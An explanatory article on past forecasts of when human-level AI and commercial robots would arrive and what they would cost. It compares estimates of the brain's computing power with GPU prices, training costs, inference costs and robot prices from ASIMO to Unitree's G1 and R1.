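# Forecasts of when strong AI and commercial intelligent machines will arrive and what they will cost, and how earlier forecasts have fared

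## What the forecast claims

Since the field of artificial intelligence began in the 1950s, people have published forecasts of when human-level machine intelligence will arrive. Many predict the first machine that can think as well as a person in about a decade, and commercial machines about a decade after that. Forecasters often include a price for the computer, and sometimes one for the robot that houses it. In an early example, John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of "building a fully intelligent machine in a decade", according to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Open Philanthropy quoted in a 2016 review of old AI forecasts.

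Strong AI is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work a person can. It is also called "human-level AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" to mean a machine that really has a mind, but people who forecast dates and prices nearly always mean a machine that can do this work.

### A specimen from 2009 and 2010

J. Storrs Hall is a computer scientist whose *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as president of the Foresight Institute, a Californian nanotechnology and AI organisation, for 2009–2010. Around that time he wrote several posts on the institute's site about when AI would arrive and what it would cost. *Early Retirement* (2009), which he wrote a week after AGI-09, the March 2009 conference in Washington where Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) surveyed AGI specialists, contains his boldest price forecasts. He wrote that even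 if a human-level AI cost a million dollars in 2020, it would cost a thousand in 2030 and one dollar in 2040, "give or take a decade".

In a follow-up, the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement — how soon?*, he used an estimate of the brain's computing power to calculate that the hardware for a brain-level machine then cost $25,000 to $250,000. He expected the price to fall to a few hundred dollars, or at most a few thousand, by 2020. He called the inventor Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029 for the software "probably a good upper bound" and guessed that it would come sooner. He thought that by about 2030 most AIs would be more intelligent than most people and a lot cheaper.

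In the Foresight Institute's *AI: how close are we?*, Hall wrote that progress should make robots "usable in another decade and skillful in another one after that". His example of the state of the art was Mahru-Z, a Korean robot maid. AFP's *S.Korean scientists develop walking robot maid* is dated 18 January 2010, so Hall's post is probably from that month or later, which puts usable robots at roughly 2020 and skillful ones at roughly 2030.

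Both of Hall's dates are about how well robots will work, not when anyone will sell them. He treated thinking and learning as a separate question from robot skill, and was more cautious about them than his prices suggest. He believed that a huge, coordinated project, if someone paid for it, could combine existing techniques into an AI "equivalent to a dull but functional human", running on one rack of servers. In the Foresight Institute's *AI: Summing up* he explained that he meant a machine that could do as broad a range of tasks as a very dull person, but would need new programming for each new task. By 2020 he expected no superintelligent AI, nor even one that could educate itself by reading Wikipedia. He gave "at least a 50% chance" to AIs that could learn something from imitation and careful verbal coaching. This is the only one of these statements with a probability, and "learn something"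 is vague enough that judges could disagree about whether it came true.

### Four claims, and the one that usually goes missing

A full forecast of this kind predicts when the first machine and the commercial machine will arrive, and what the computer and the body will cost. Any of these predictions can be wrong while the others are right. Computers could reach the forecast price on time without anyone knowing what program to run on them. Or the program could exist while a body with working hands still costs more than ten years of a cleaner's wages.

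Hall explicitly forecast the date of the first machine and the price of the computer, but he was less precise about the commercial date. He expected narrow machines such as "maids and chauffeurs" in the 2020s, running on very cheap hardware, alongside more expensive machines that learn and innovate. In *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*, a letter to the institute's supporters, he wrote that AI and nanotechnology would begin to have major effects outside the laboratories in "the next decade or two". He gave no price for the robot's body. The car and the house in his comparison refer to the price of the computer alone.

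Moravec's forecasts are more nearly complete. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) thought that general-purpose "universal" robots needed at least another decade of development. He expected factories to use them first and some households to follow once the price had fallen. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) laid out four generations of robots, a decade apart. Robots with the brain power of a reptile would come in 2000–2010, and robots with the general competence of a human in 2030–2040. This reverses the usual two-stage order, because the products arrive thirty years before strong AI.

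Moravec, though, offers only a comparison for the cost of the body. He wrote that the best robots of the early 1990s "cost as much as houses", including their computers, and that later ones would become "cheap enough for some households", but he gave no price. One reason may be that he didn't regard the body as the difficulty. In *Rise of the Robots*, the *Scientific American* article from which Hall took Moravec's date of 2040, he wrote that the obstacle was the artificial brain, not the mechanics. Hall had a further reason to pass over the body, since a robot could use a wireless link to a stationary computer, and plenty of work, such as office work, needs no robot.

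The price of the computer, one of the four claims, depends on the date and budget the forecast assumes. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) described how his own figures had changed. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a computer with the brain's power in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he was thinking of a supercomputer in about 20 years, given the kind of effort that went into the weapons laboratories. In the mid-1980s he forecast a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s a $1,000 one by about 2030. Over the same years, his estimate of the brain's power rose from one trillion to 100 trillion operations per second. His dates for human-level hardware mean little without the prices that went with them.

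The assumed rate of decline matters just as much. Hall's drop from a million dollars in 2020 to a thousand in 2030 is a thousandfold fall in ten years. His follow-up post, which goes from $25,000 in about 2009 to a few hundred dollars in 2020, implies a fall closer to a hundredfold. In 1993 Moravec put the historical pace at a thousandfold every twenty years, or about thirtyfold a decade, though he later found that the decline had sped up in the 1990s. At thirtyfold a decade, Hall's million-dollar AI of 2020 would still cost about $1,000 in 2040, a thousand times his figure for that year.

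### Which machine would count

By Hall's own standard, an AI must be able to do the range of things people can do, as flexibly as people do, and learn them the way people do. As practical checks, he pointed to the Wozniak test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar house and makes coffee, and the Nilsson test, in which a machine does the jobs people are paid for. He doubted that any robot of 2010 would come close to passing either.

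Surveys use other wordings, and the two that matter most appear in the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) has arrived when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. The 69-year gap is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

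AI Impacts told respondents to the HLMI question to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so a machine could meet the standard even if nobody had bought one. A commercial machine is one that a company sells or rents at a price buyers pay for the work it does. Mahru-Z, a robot built by the Korea Institute of Science and Technology, was not a commercial machine. AFP reported that, after two years of development, it recognised people and could turn on microwave ovens and washing machines. But an operator could control its every movement from a distance, and the institute told The Korea Times (2010) that mass production for commercial use was a long way off.

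Luke Muehlhauser, who studied AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project in 2016, defined HLMI numerically. The machine must do 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics at least as well as the median paid worker in each. It may need no more than six months of training for each occupation and may cost no more than 10,000 times as much as that worker. The table compares four possible machines with these standards.

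| Machine | Strong AI | HLMI (Muehlhauser) | HLMI (AI Impacts) | Commercial machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that passes a test, such as posing as a person in typed conversation | Not on that evidence alone | No | No | If buyers want what it does |
| Program that does any desk job, at any price | Yes, or close to it | No, too many occupations need hands | No | If the price suits buyers |
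| Robot that does housework, at any price | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Robot that does housework more cheaply than a person | No | No | No | Yes, once someone sells it |

The cheap housework robot is the one a household would buy, though it fails every test of general intelligence. The desk-job program would be the most important machine on the list, but it would not count as HLMI under either definition. Forecasters who have different rows in mind can give dates decades apart without disagreeing about any facts. *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, a summary by destinyland on the news site Slashdot, reports that AGI-09 respondents gave dates for four milestones: passing a third-grade school test, passing a Turing test (the typed conversation in the table), doing work worthy of a Nobel prize, and reaching superhuman intelligence. Muehlhauser complained that forecasters rarely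 say which level of capability they mean, which makes it unclear how to combine their answers.

Muehlhauser allows a machine to cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker it replaces. A machine that replaced a $25-an-hour clerk for $250,000 an hour would qualify, but nobody would rent it for clerical work. Its price would have to fall ten-thousandfold before it could compete with the clerk. That would take about 13 years at the thousandfold-a-decade rate in Hall's first post, 20 years at the hundredfold rate in his second, and about 27 years at Moravec's historical rate. So if the first machine cost the most Muehlhauser allows, the price of computing alone would put one to three decades between a working strong AI and one worth hiring. This is a reasonable argument for the two-stage forecast, but it assumes that computing makes up nearly all of the machine's cost, which is doubtful for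 anything with a body. It also assumes that buyers move as soon as the price is right, which they often don't. The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that Bell Labs began developing Unix in 1969 and that companies were not shipping commercial versions until 15 years later. He argued that hardware takes longer still.

Muehlhauser's definition also gives a reason to doubt the two-stage order. He expected that by the time machines reached human level in the last occupation on the list, they would be far beyond it in many others. People would presumably be buying work of that quality well before machines reached human level in the last occupation.

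### Measuring the computer

Forecasters of Moravec's generation measured computers in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a very basic step, such as adding two ten-digit numbers. Robotics researchers had about one MIPS through the 1970s and 1980s, and a $1,099 laptop had about 10,000 when Moravec wrote for Scientific American. Hall used teraops, trillions of operations per second, so one teraop is a million MIPS. Later writers mostly use FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which counts arithmetic on numbers that can have a fractional part. The units don't convert exactly, because an instruction and a floating-point operation are different amounts of work, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain's computing power.

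All three figures are speeds, which describe the computing power needed to run a system. Training a system, or producing its skills, takes a total number of operations, which is speed multiplied by time. A computer at 100 teraops, the top of Hall's range for human-level thought, performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations in a year. Even if 100 teraops is enough to run a useful system, that total may not be enough to train one.

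In 1993, Moravec distinguished between the computing power a robot carries and the power used to train it. His first-generation robot would carry 1,000 MIPS on board, while supercomputers of about 100,000 MIPS would run the learning programs that produced its skills. For the next generation, he gave 30,000 MIPS on board and 3,000,000 at the factory, again a hundred times as much.

Hall's price range, from a car to a house, covers only the computer that runs the AI. Over three years of continuous use, a $25,000 computer costs about 95 cents an hour and a $250,000 one about $9.50, before electricity. By his figures, hardware in 2009 would already have been cheap enough to compete with many wages if the software had existed. Hall called the development project economically infeasible, comparing it with "the economic value of one more dull human". Copying changes that comparison, because a developer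 pays for the training once and can then sell the result many times. Hall himself noted that "once learned, copying is cheap". His price for the computer is therefore very little help in predicting when the first machine would arrive.

### What could test each claim

Prices are the easiest part to check. Comparing estimates of the brain's computing power with the market price of chips tests the claim about the computer, although it cannot show that anyone has the software. Sale prices of actual robots test the claim about the body. The time between a working machine and a product can be checked against the history of machines, such as driverless cars, that worked long before they were sold.

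The first machine's arrival date is harder to check, because a forecast for 2040 cannot fail before 2040. Reading a famous prediction in context can establish what its author promised and on what conditions. Moravec's 1974 forecast of ten years, for example, depended on an Apollo-scale budget that never came. But a few famous cases may not be typical. Catalogues of published predictions cover more cases, though only the predictions with early dates have had time to fail. Surveys of experts measure what informed people believed in a given year, not whether they were right. Forecasts on shorter-term questions can be scored once the answers are known, and trend models can be scored against newer data. These scores cover narrower things than strong AI, such as a benchmark result two years ahead, and a forecaster who does well on them may still be badly wrong about 2040.

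## Estimates of the brain's computing power and its price

The hardware-parity argument derives a date for strong AI from the price of computers. A forecaster estimates how many operations per second a computer would need to do the brain's work and finds out what that much computing costs today. The forecaster then works out how fast the price is falling and how low it must go before anyone would use the machine in place of a person. The forecast for strong AI is the year when the price gets that low, provided that somebody has written the software by then. The software condition is the only part of the argument that isn't quantified.

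### From the retina to the whole brain

The best-known estimate is in Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did similar work. A human retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in the image, ten times a second. The robot programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he multiplied by that ratio to get 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. In Scientific American he compared weights instead, got a ratio of 75,000, and rounded to the same total.

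Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the weakest step. In the mid-1980s Moravec scaled by the number of neurons, which gave only 10 trillion operations per second. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and his estimate rose tenfold. Hall thought the new figure was more of an upper bound. He argued that the retina is probably highly optimised for its one job, that it doesn't learn, and that much of the brain is just wiring. His point about learning seems to support a higher estimate, though, since learning presumably takes extra computing.

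Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a general-purpose computer running at about 3 million MIPS. That is one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate because nobody had measured that fraction, and a third would have sounded just as plausible if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power.

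Moravec argued that the first computers powerful enough for AI would not be used for it. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and could already do a few million MIPS, but he saw no reason to use one to make a single artificial person when people were plentiful and cheap. He thought such machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than the people they replaced, which he expected to happen when the computer cost about $1,000. Computer performance was then doubling about every 12 months, and he expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

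Ray Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was a hundred times higher than Moravec's, but his date was earlier. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he put the requirement at 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) calculations per second and expected that much computing to cost $1,000 by around 2020. Hall derived the same figure in the Foresight Institute's *HEPP* (short for "human equivalent processing power"). The brain has up to 100 billion neurons, each with up to 10,000 connections and firing up to 100 times a second. Multiplying these gives 10¹⁷, which Hall divided by ten because the brain doesn't run at full capacity all the time. Kurzweil's figure applies if a programmer has to imitate the brain neuron by neuron, while Moravec's applies if efficient programs can do the same job as large groups of neurons without copying each one.

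### Hall's sum and the prices since

Hall took Moravec's 100 teraops as his upper estimate and 10 teraops as his lower one. The Foresight Institute's follow-up post on early retirement gives his price for the cheapest raw computing of 2009 as about $2,500 per teraop, for Nvidia's Tesla graphics processors in a system with enough memory and storage to use them. At that price, 10 teraops cost $25,000 and 100 teraops cost $250,000.

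He didn't show how he got from there to "a few hundred, or at most a few thousand" dollars by 2020. If computing per dollar doubles every 18 months, it improves about a hundredfold in ten years. That would bring the range down to $250 to $2,500, which roughly fits his estimate.

Nvidia launched the RTX 3080, a graphics card for gamers, in September 2020 at a list price of $699. Its peak speed is about 30 trillion operations per second (30 teraops), so it cost roughly $23 per teraop. At that price, 10 to 100 teraops cost about $230 to $2,300, so Hall's forecast looks almost exactly right.

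This comparison makes Hall's forecast look better than it was. He started from an expensive machine and assumed too fast a decline, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. His starting price was for a complete system with professional processors, while $699 bought only a gaming card. *HEPP* had already noted that gaming hardware offered a couple of teraflops for about $500, or $250 per teraop, so the price of gaming cards fell about tenfold in eleven years, not a hundredfold. Professional hardware fell somewhat more. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives a price of about $10,000 for Nvidia's V100, which reaches roughly 100 teraops. That is $100 per teraop, 25 times less than Hall's starting price.

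The price of computing power has fallen less since 2020. The RTX 5090, which Nvidia launched in January 2025 at $1,999, has a peak speed of about 105 teraops. That is $19 per teraop, only slightly less than for the 2020 card, and shops have often charged more than the list price. The processors for Hall's machine would still cost roughly $200 to $2,000 in 2026.

Moravec's hardware forecast has come out well. A home computer with an RTX 5090 reaches his 100 trillion operations per second about five years before his deadline, though the card alone costs twice his $1,000. Kurzweil's forecast has not come out well, since 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2020 would have taken more than 300 gaming cards costing about $235,000 altogether. Hall (2006), in *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, was nearly as bold, with a table in which $1,000 buys one teraop in 2010 and 1,000 teraops in 2020. The 2010 figure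 was too low, since gaming hardware had passed it by 2009, and the 2020 figure was more than twenty times too high.

These trends are hard to pin down partly because the meaning of "an operation" has changed. Chips do arithmetic faster on numbers with fewer digits, and neural networks tolerate the loss of precision. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimated that, at recent rates, a tenfold fall in price would take 17 years for standard 32-bit arithmetic, 10 years for 16-bit arithmetic, and 5 years for a combined 16-bit multiply-and-add that newer chips do in one step. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which covers a larger set of processors, found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, or rose tenfold in about eight. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) points out that "Huang's law",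 a much faster trend named after Nvidia's chief executive, mixes 16-bit results with 4-bit ones.

Peak speed also overstates a chip's usable computing power. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* gives 10¹⁴ operations per second as a very conservative upper bound on what AGI needs, and notes that a single RTX 4090 gaming card comes close. According to a reply, however, the card reaches this speed only when multiplying dense blocks of numbers. Most connections in a brain are inactive at any moment, and a graphics processor handles such sparse activity much less efficiently.

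### How the choice of method moves the date

Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate the computing power that would be enough to match the brain:

- The mechanistic method asks how much computing it takes to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce what it does.
- The functional method scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, as Moravec did with the retina.
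- The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and the physics of computing to set a ceiling.
- The communication method looks at how much information moves around the brain.

He put most weight on the mechanistic method, which suggested that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. He gave less weight to estimates from the retina, partly because it differs from the rest of the brain and partly because it isn't clear how much computing power it would take to fully reproduce even the retina. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on any of this.

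At the V100's price of $100 per teraop, a machine at the bottom of Carlsmith's range cost $1,000 in 2020, one at his more-likely-than-not figure cost $100,000, and one at the top cost $10 million. The published estimates that AI Impacts collected in *Brain performance in FLOPS* range much more widely, from 10¹² to 10²⁸. Most of the highest ones are for emulating a brain, which means running a detailed copy of a particular one. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that this would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a model of firing neurons, 10²² for one that includes the cells' electrical behaviour in detail, and 10²⁵ for one that includes their chemistry. A machine could presumably be intelligent without copying all of that detail.

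Katja Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, converted several of these estimates into hourly costs. She found that, at 2015 prices, hardware to match the brain cost $3 an hour by Moravec's estimate, $1,000 by Kurzweil's, and between $100,000 and $1 trillion by Sandberg and Bostrom's. Assuming that prices would fall tenfold every four years, she calculated when the hardware would compete with a person who costs $100 an hour. By Moravec's estimate this happened in about 2009, and for the most detailed emulation it would happen in 2055.

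Grace also disagreed with Moravec about how cheap the machine has to be. A $1,000 computer that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, while the work it replaces may be worth several hundred times that. She thought someone would build the machine once it cost about $1 million. The price would take about 12 years to fall from $1 million to $1,000 at her rate of decline, and almost 25 years at Epoch AI's.

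The table shows how much these choices matter. Its third column uses Grace's prices and her rate of decline. The last two columns start from the V100's price in 2020 and use Epoch AI's slower rate. Starting from the cheaper gaming card would make the dates in those two columns about five years earlier.

| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | $100 an hour, fast decline | $1 million machine, slow decline | $1,000 machine, slow decline |
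|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 2009 | Before 2020 | 2028 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 2015 | Before 2020 | 2036 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | 2019 | 2020 | 2045 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2027 | 2036 | 2061 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10²² | 2043 | 2069 | 2094 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | 2055 | 2094 | 2118 |

If Carlsmith is right, the two most detailed emulations require far more computing power than intelligence does, and forecasters can probably ignore them. The remaining dates still run from 2009 to 2061, and a forecaster can arrive at almost any decade in that range without an arithmetic error.

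AI Impacts also compared computers with the brain by communication instead of arithmetic, since moving information around a large computer is often harder than calculating with it. The unit is "traversed edges per second", the number of links in a network that a computer can follow each second. The group's *Costs of human-level hardware* estimated that a machine matching the brain on this measure in 2015 would have cost $200 million to $7 billion, or $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. Its *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* estimated that the cost would reach $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years, between 2022 and 2029. This assumed the same tenfold fall every four years, which the group called a "fairly wild guess". If the cost fell half as fast, the range would be roughly 2029 to 2043.

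### Cheap hardware without the machine

On the lower estimates, computers matched the brain's processing power years ago. Hall wrote in 2006 that a corporation with a million dollars to spend could already afford enough processing power for a cleverly programmed AI, and added, "We only need to know how to program it." Grace wrote in 2015 that if Moravec's estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution". By 2020 a $699 graphics card could provide 30 teraops, well within Hall's range, but nobody had a program that would make it as intelligent as a person.

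So either the lower estimates of the brain's computing power were wrong or cheap hardware isn't enough for strong AI. We can't tell which from the absence of strong AI, because anyone who believes it will arrive once hardware matches the brain can adopt a higher estimate and a later date. But there is direct evidence about what else it took to build today's AI systems, and most of it concerns training.

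Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture. Training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many. Language models take far more to train. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a possible training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. This implies that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A computer running at Hall's upper figure of 100 teraops would need more than 6,000 years to train GPT-4.

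Moravec's plan to train robots on supercomputers at the factory covers part of this. In 1998 he put the power of those supercomputers at perhaps 1,000 times that of the robot's own computer, up from his 1993 figure of about 100 times. A factory computer 1,000 times as fast as his estimate of the brain would still need more than six years to train GPT-4. His $1,000 rule covers only the computer inside the robot.

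Training also takes data, which none of these estimates include. According to Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat the older kind of network on pictures only after training on many more than the one million images in ImageNet, the standard collection. Even a forecaster in 1998 who knew the price of every chip in 2020 might not have known how many pictures or pages of text a network would need, or where they would come from.

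Better algorithms made a large difference too. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing needed to train a network to a fixed accuracy on ImageNet fell by a factor of 44. For language models, the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that read handwritten digits and cut its error rate by 60% using techniques developed since.

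Moravec and Kurzweil had both considered software. Kurzweil told Forbes that the controversy had moved on to algorithms, which he expected to find by scanning the brain and working out how each region operates. He thought effective models of most of the brain would exist within two decades, a period that ended in 2025. The hardware arrived later than he forecast, and the leading AI systems are networks trained largely on human writing, not reconstructions of brain regions.

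Moravec argued in his defence that the speed of progress in software depends on hardware. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, or as he joked, "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec countered that computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but tight budgets kept most AI programs at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs that read text and recognised speech began to work.

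His example of reading printed text shows how this could happen. When ordinary computers reached about 10 MIPS, in the late 1980s, programmers wrote reading programs by hand, with a separate detector for each part of a letter. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones eventually learned everything that way. Learning from examples was a much older idea, but it became practical only with these faster computers.

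The same argument has since become common. Shah and colleagues cite Moravec along with Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who wrote in 2019 that general methods that use computing power are the most effective in the end, mainly because computing keeps getting cheaper. The transformer supports Sutton's view, since its advantage on pictures appeared only at a scale that earlier researchers couldn't have afforded. McCarthy's view that the computers of his day were sufficient now looks much worse than Moravec's view that they were far too slow.

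But this defence explains only why progress came after cheap hardware, not when it would come. It also overstates the role of falling prices. Shah and colleagues report that the computing used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, a total increase of more than 200 million times. At Epoch AI's rate, computing per dollar improved only about fiftyfold over the same period. Chips designed for low-precision arithmetic improved faster, and training runs became longer, but much of the remaining growth came from developers spending more.

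Moravec thought it would make no sense to use a $20 million computer to produce one artificial person. Developers now spend more than that on a single training run because they can sell the result to millions of customers at once. Moravec knew that software could be copied, and wrote that each customer's copy is "born" fully educated, but he left copying out of his rule about price.

### What people pay in 2025 and 2026

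In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. For hardware, they counted only the share of its value that each run uses up. The largest items for models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were chips and staff, each costing tens of millions of dollars. If the trend has held since GPT-4 came out in 2023, a leading model in 2026 costs about 14 times as much to train, or at least several hundred million dollars. This extrapolates from a 2024 study, so actual costs could be quite different.

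These costs have risen, whereas Moravec forecast that the price of a human-level computer would fall from one decade to the next. Computing has become cheaper per operation in the 2020s, but developers have used so much more of it that their total spending on it has risen every year.

Using a trained model is a separate cost, and it has fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed score on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell about five- to tenfold a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had found declines of ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test.

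The studies disagree partly because they priced different things. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text roughly the length of a short word. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that could reach a given score, while *The Price of Progress* tracked the cost of running the whole test. Newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of reasoning before answering, so they may cost less per token but more per question. If the price per token falls by 90% but the model writes 30 times as many tokens, the answer costs three times as much. The studies also cover different periods. *The Price of Progress* covers April 2024 to November 2025, so it misses any early price cuts in 2023, when the market was new. It also includes almost ten times as many models per test as Epoch AI did.

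For someone deciding whether to replace a worker, the cost of the whole task is the better guide, but a test measures only part of that cost. Test questions have known answers, so the measured price covers only running the model. A buyer also pays for failed attempts and for a person to find the mistakes. If a model succeeds half the time at a job, and each attempt costs $2 to run and $10 to check, a good result costs about $24. If the model were free, the buyer would save only $4 of that.

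Hall's boldest forecast, a fall from $1 million to $1,000 in ten years, requires the price to halve every year. Computer hardware prices have fallen much more slowly than that since 2009. The cost of reaching a given test score with AI has fallen faster than he assumed, because better algorithms and competition between companies have added to the savings on hardware. At a rate of five- to tenfold a year, a thousandfold drop takes three to four years. However, Hall's forecast was for the price of a human-level AI, which can start to fall only after someone builds one.

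## What robot bodies have cost

The price of robot bodies has fallen a lot since 2000, but in jumps, and the cheapest humanoid robots on sale in 2026 can't pick anything up. A robot's "cost" can mean four different figures. The parts cost is what the maker pays for motors, sensors and other components. The list price is what a buyer pays now, while a promised price is what a company expects to charge later, usually once it makes far more robots. The cost per hour of useful work depends on the robot's price, how long it lasts, how fast it works and how often a person has to help it.

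### From ASIMO to Baxter

Honda unveiled ASIMO, a child-sized walking robot, in November 2000. A year later it introduced a version for rent in Japan that could climb stairs, follow voice commands and guide visitors (Honda, 2001). Digital Journal reported a fee of 20 million yen a year, then $166,200, or 2 million yen a day. IBM Japan rented one as a receptionist, and Computerworld reported that a Tokyo science museum paid the same yearly rate for a guide. Time later wrote that more than 100 ASIMOs existed, "selling at just under $1 million apiece". But Honda rented the robot out and did not sell it in 2001, so Time's figure may be an estimate of what each one cost to build.

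Willow Garage, a Californian robotics company, began selling its PR2 robot in 2010. It had a wheeled base, two arms with grippers, two computers, cameras and a laser scanner, and IEEE Spectrum gives its price as $400,000. That was more than a typical American house, so Moravec's comparison with the price of a house still held. Scientific American's *Open-source personal robotics seeks a community to make it affordable* reported that people who had contributed significant open-source software could buy one for $280,000, and that Willow Garage hoped standard components would lower the price, as they had for personal computers. Instead, the company made a cheaper version by removing components, including one arm. Popular Science's *Willow Garage Introduces Discount PR2 SE, a One-Armed Personal Robot* (2011) reported that it cost $285,000. Only about two dozen laboratories had a PR2 at the time.

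Rethink Robotics, which Rodney Brooks co-founded, launched the Baxter robot in 2012 for $22,000, less than a tenth of the price of the one-armed PR2. Baxter had two arms with seven joints each but couldn't drive around. Owano (2012), in *Your next assembly lines may have Baxter robot doing pick-up*, quoted the company's claim of "zero integration required", meaning a factory would not have to pay specialists to install it. The research version cost the same and came with a service plan (Rethink Robotics, 2013).

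Rethink Robotics made its robots cheap by putting a spring-like part in each joint, according to ASME's *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics*. The springs softened collisions with people and let the robot measure force, so it could use light motors and cheap gearboxes instead of the powerful motors and precise gearboxes in conventional arms. But the springs also made the arms imprecise. Rapid-Line, a Michigan metal fabricator, bought two of Rethink's Baxter robots to load its machines, and they missed their target positions so often that the staff spent a lot of time troubleshooting. Paul Maeder, an early investor, said the software to compensate for the springs cost more than conventional software, which used up some of the savings.

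Rethink's later and more precise robot, the one-armed Sawyer, cost about $26,000 with accessories. Arms from its Danish competitor Universal Robots started at nearly $50,000, without a gripper or camera, and they took over the market. Customers were willing to pay twice as much for an arm that returned to exactly the same place every time. Guizzo and Ackerman reported in *Rethink Robotics, Pioneer of Collaborative Robots, Shuts Down* that Rethink had raised $150 million by the time it closed in 2018.

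### Prices in 2025 and 2026

The Chinese company Unitree sells its G1 humanoid for $13,500, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*. According to RTVI's *Цены на гуманоидных роботов в России обвалились на 42% за год*, a report on falling humanoid prices in Russia, the basic version can walk, crouch, keep its balance and carry about 2 kg in each arm, but a hand with moving fingers is available only as an option on a different version. One seller told a customer that the robot works only under an operator's control. In September 2026, Inc. Russia reported that an improved G1+, with stronger motors and better cameras, would sell for the same price.

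Unitree's smaller R1 is cheaper still. Qubit's *Megérkezett Magyarországra az olcsó humanoid robot, amit tökéletes képpel hirdetnek* (2026) gives a list price of $4,900 before tax and shipping, for a robot with rigid fists for hands and a battery that lasts about an hour. The Hungarian distributor charges 3,990,000 forints, more than twice the list price. 王 (2026), in *宇树R1人形机器人开放现货销售，起售价2.99万元*, found the R1 Air listed on Unitree's website at 29,900 yuan and the standard R1 at 39,900. Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) reported at the time that Unitree had cut the R1's starting price from 39,900 yuan to 29,900, but much of that apparent cut was the difference in price between the two models.

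NEO, from the American-Norwegian company 1X, is the home robot with the best-known price. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that 1X charges $20,000 for early access or $499 a month, and takes a $200 deposit. Lichtenberg wrote in March 2026 that 1X was already renting NEO out, but 1X said in its launch announcement that subscribers would get their robots later than buyers.

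Some companies don't publish a price. Agility Robotics, which makes a warehouse humanoid called Digit, had revenue of about $1.78 million in 2025. Da Costa reports in *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street* that more than half of it came from five robots bought by one of Agility's own investors. Each robot cost more than $178,000 if the money was for the robots alone.

The table adjusts older prices for inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 80% from 2001 to 2025, almost 50% from 2010 to 2025, and about 40% from 2012 to 2025. Prices from 2024 onwards are not adjusted.

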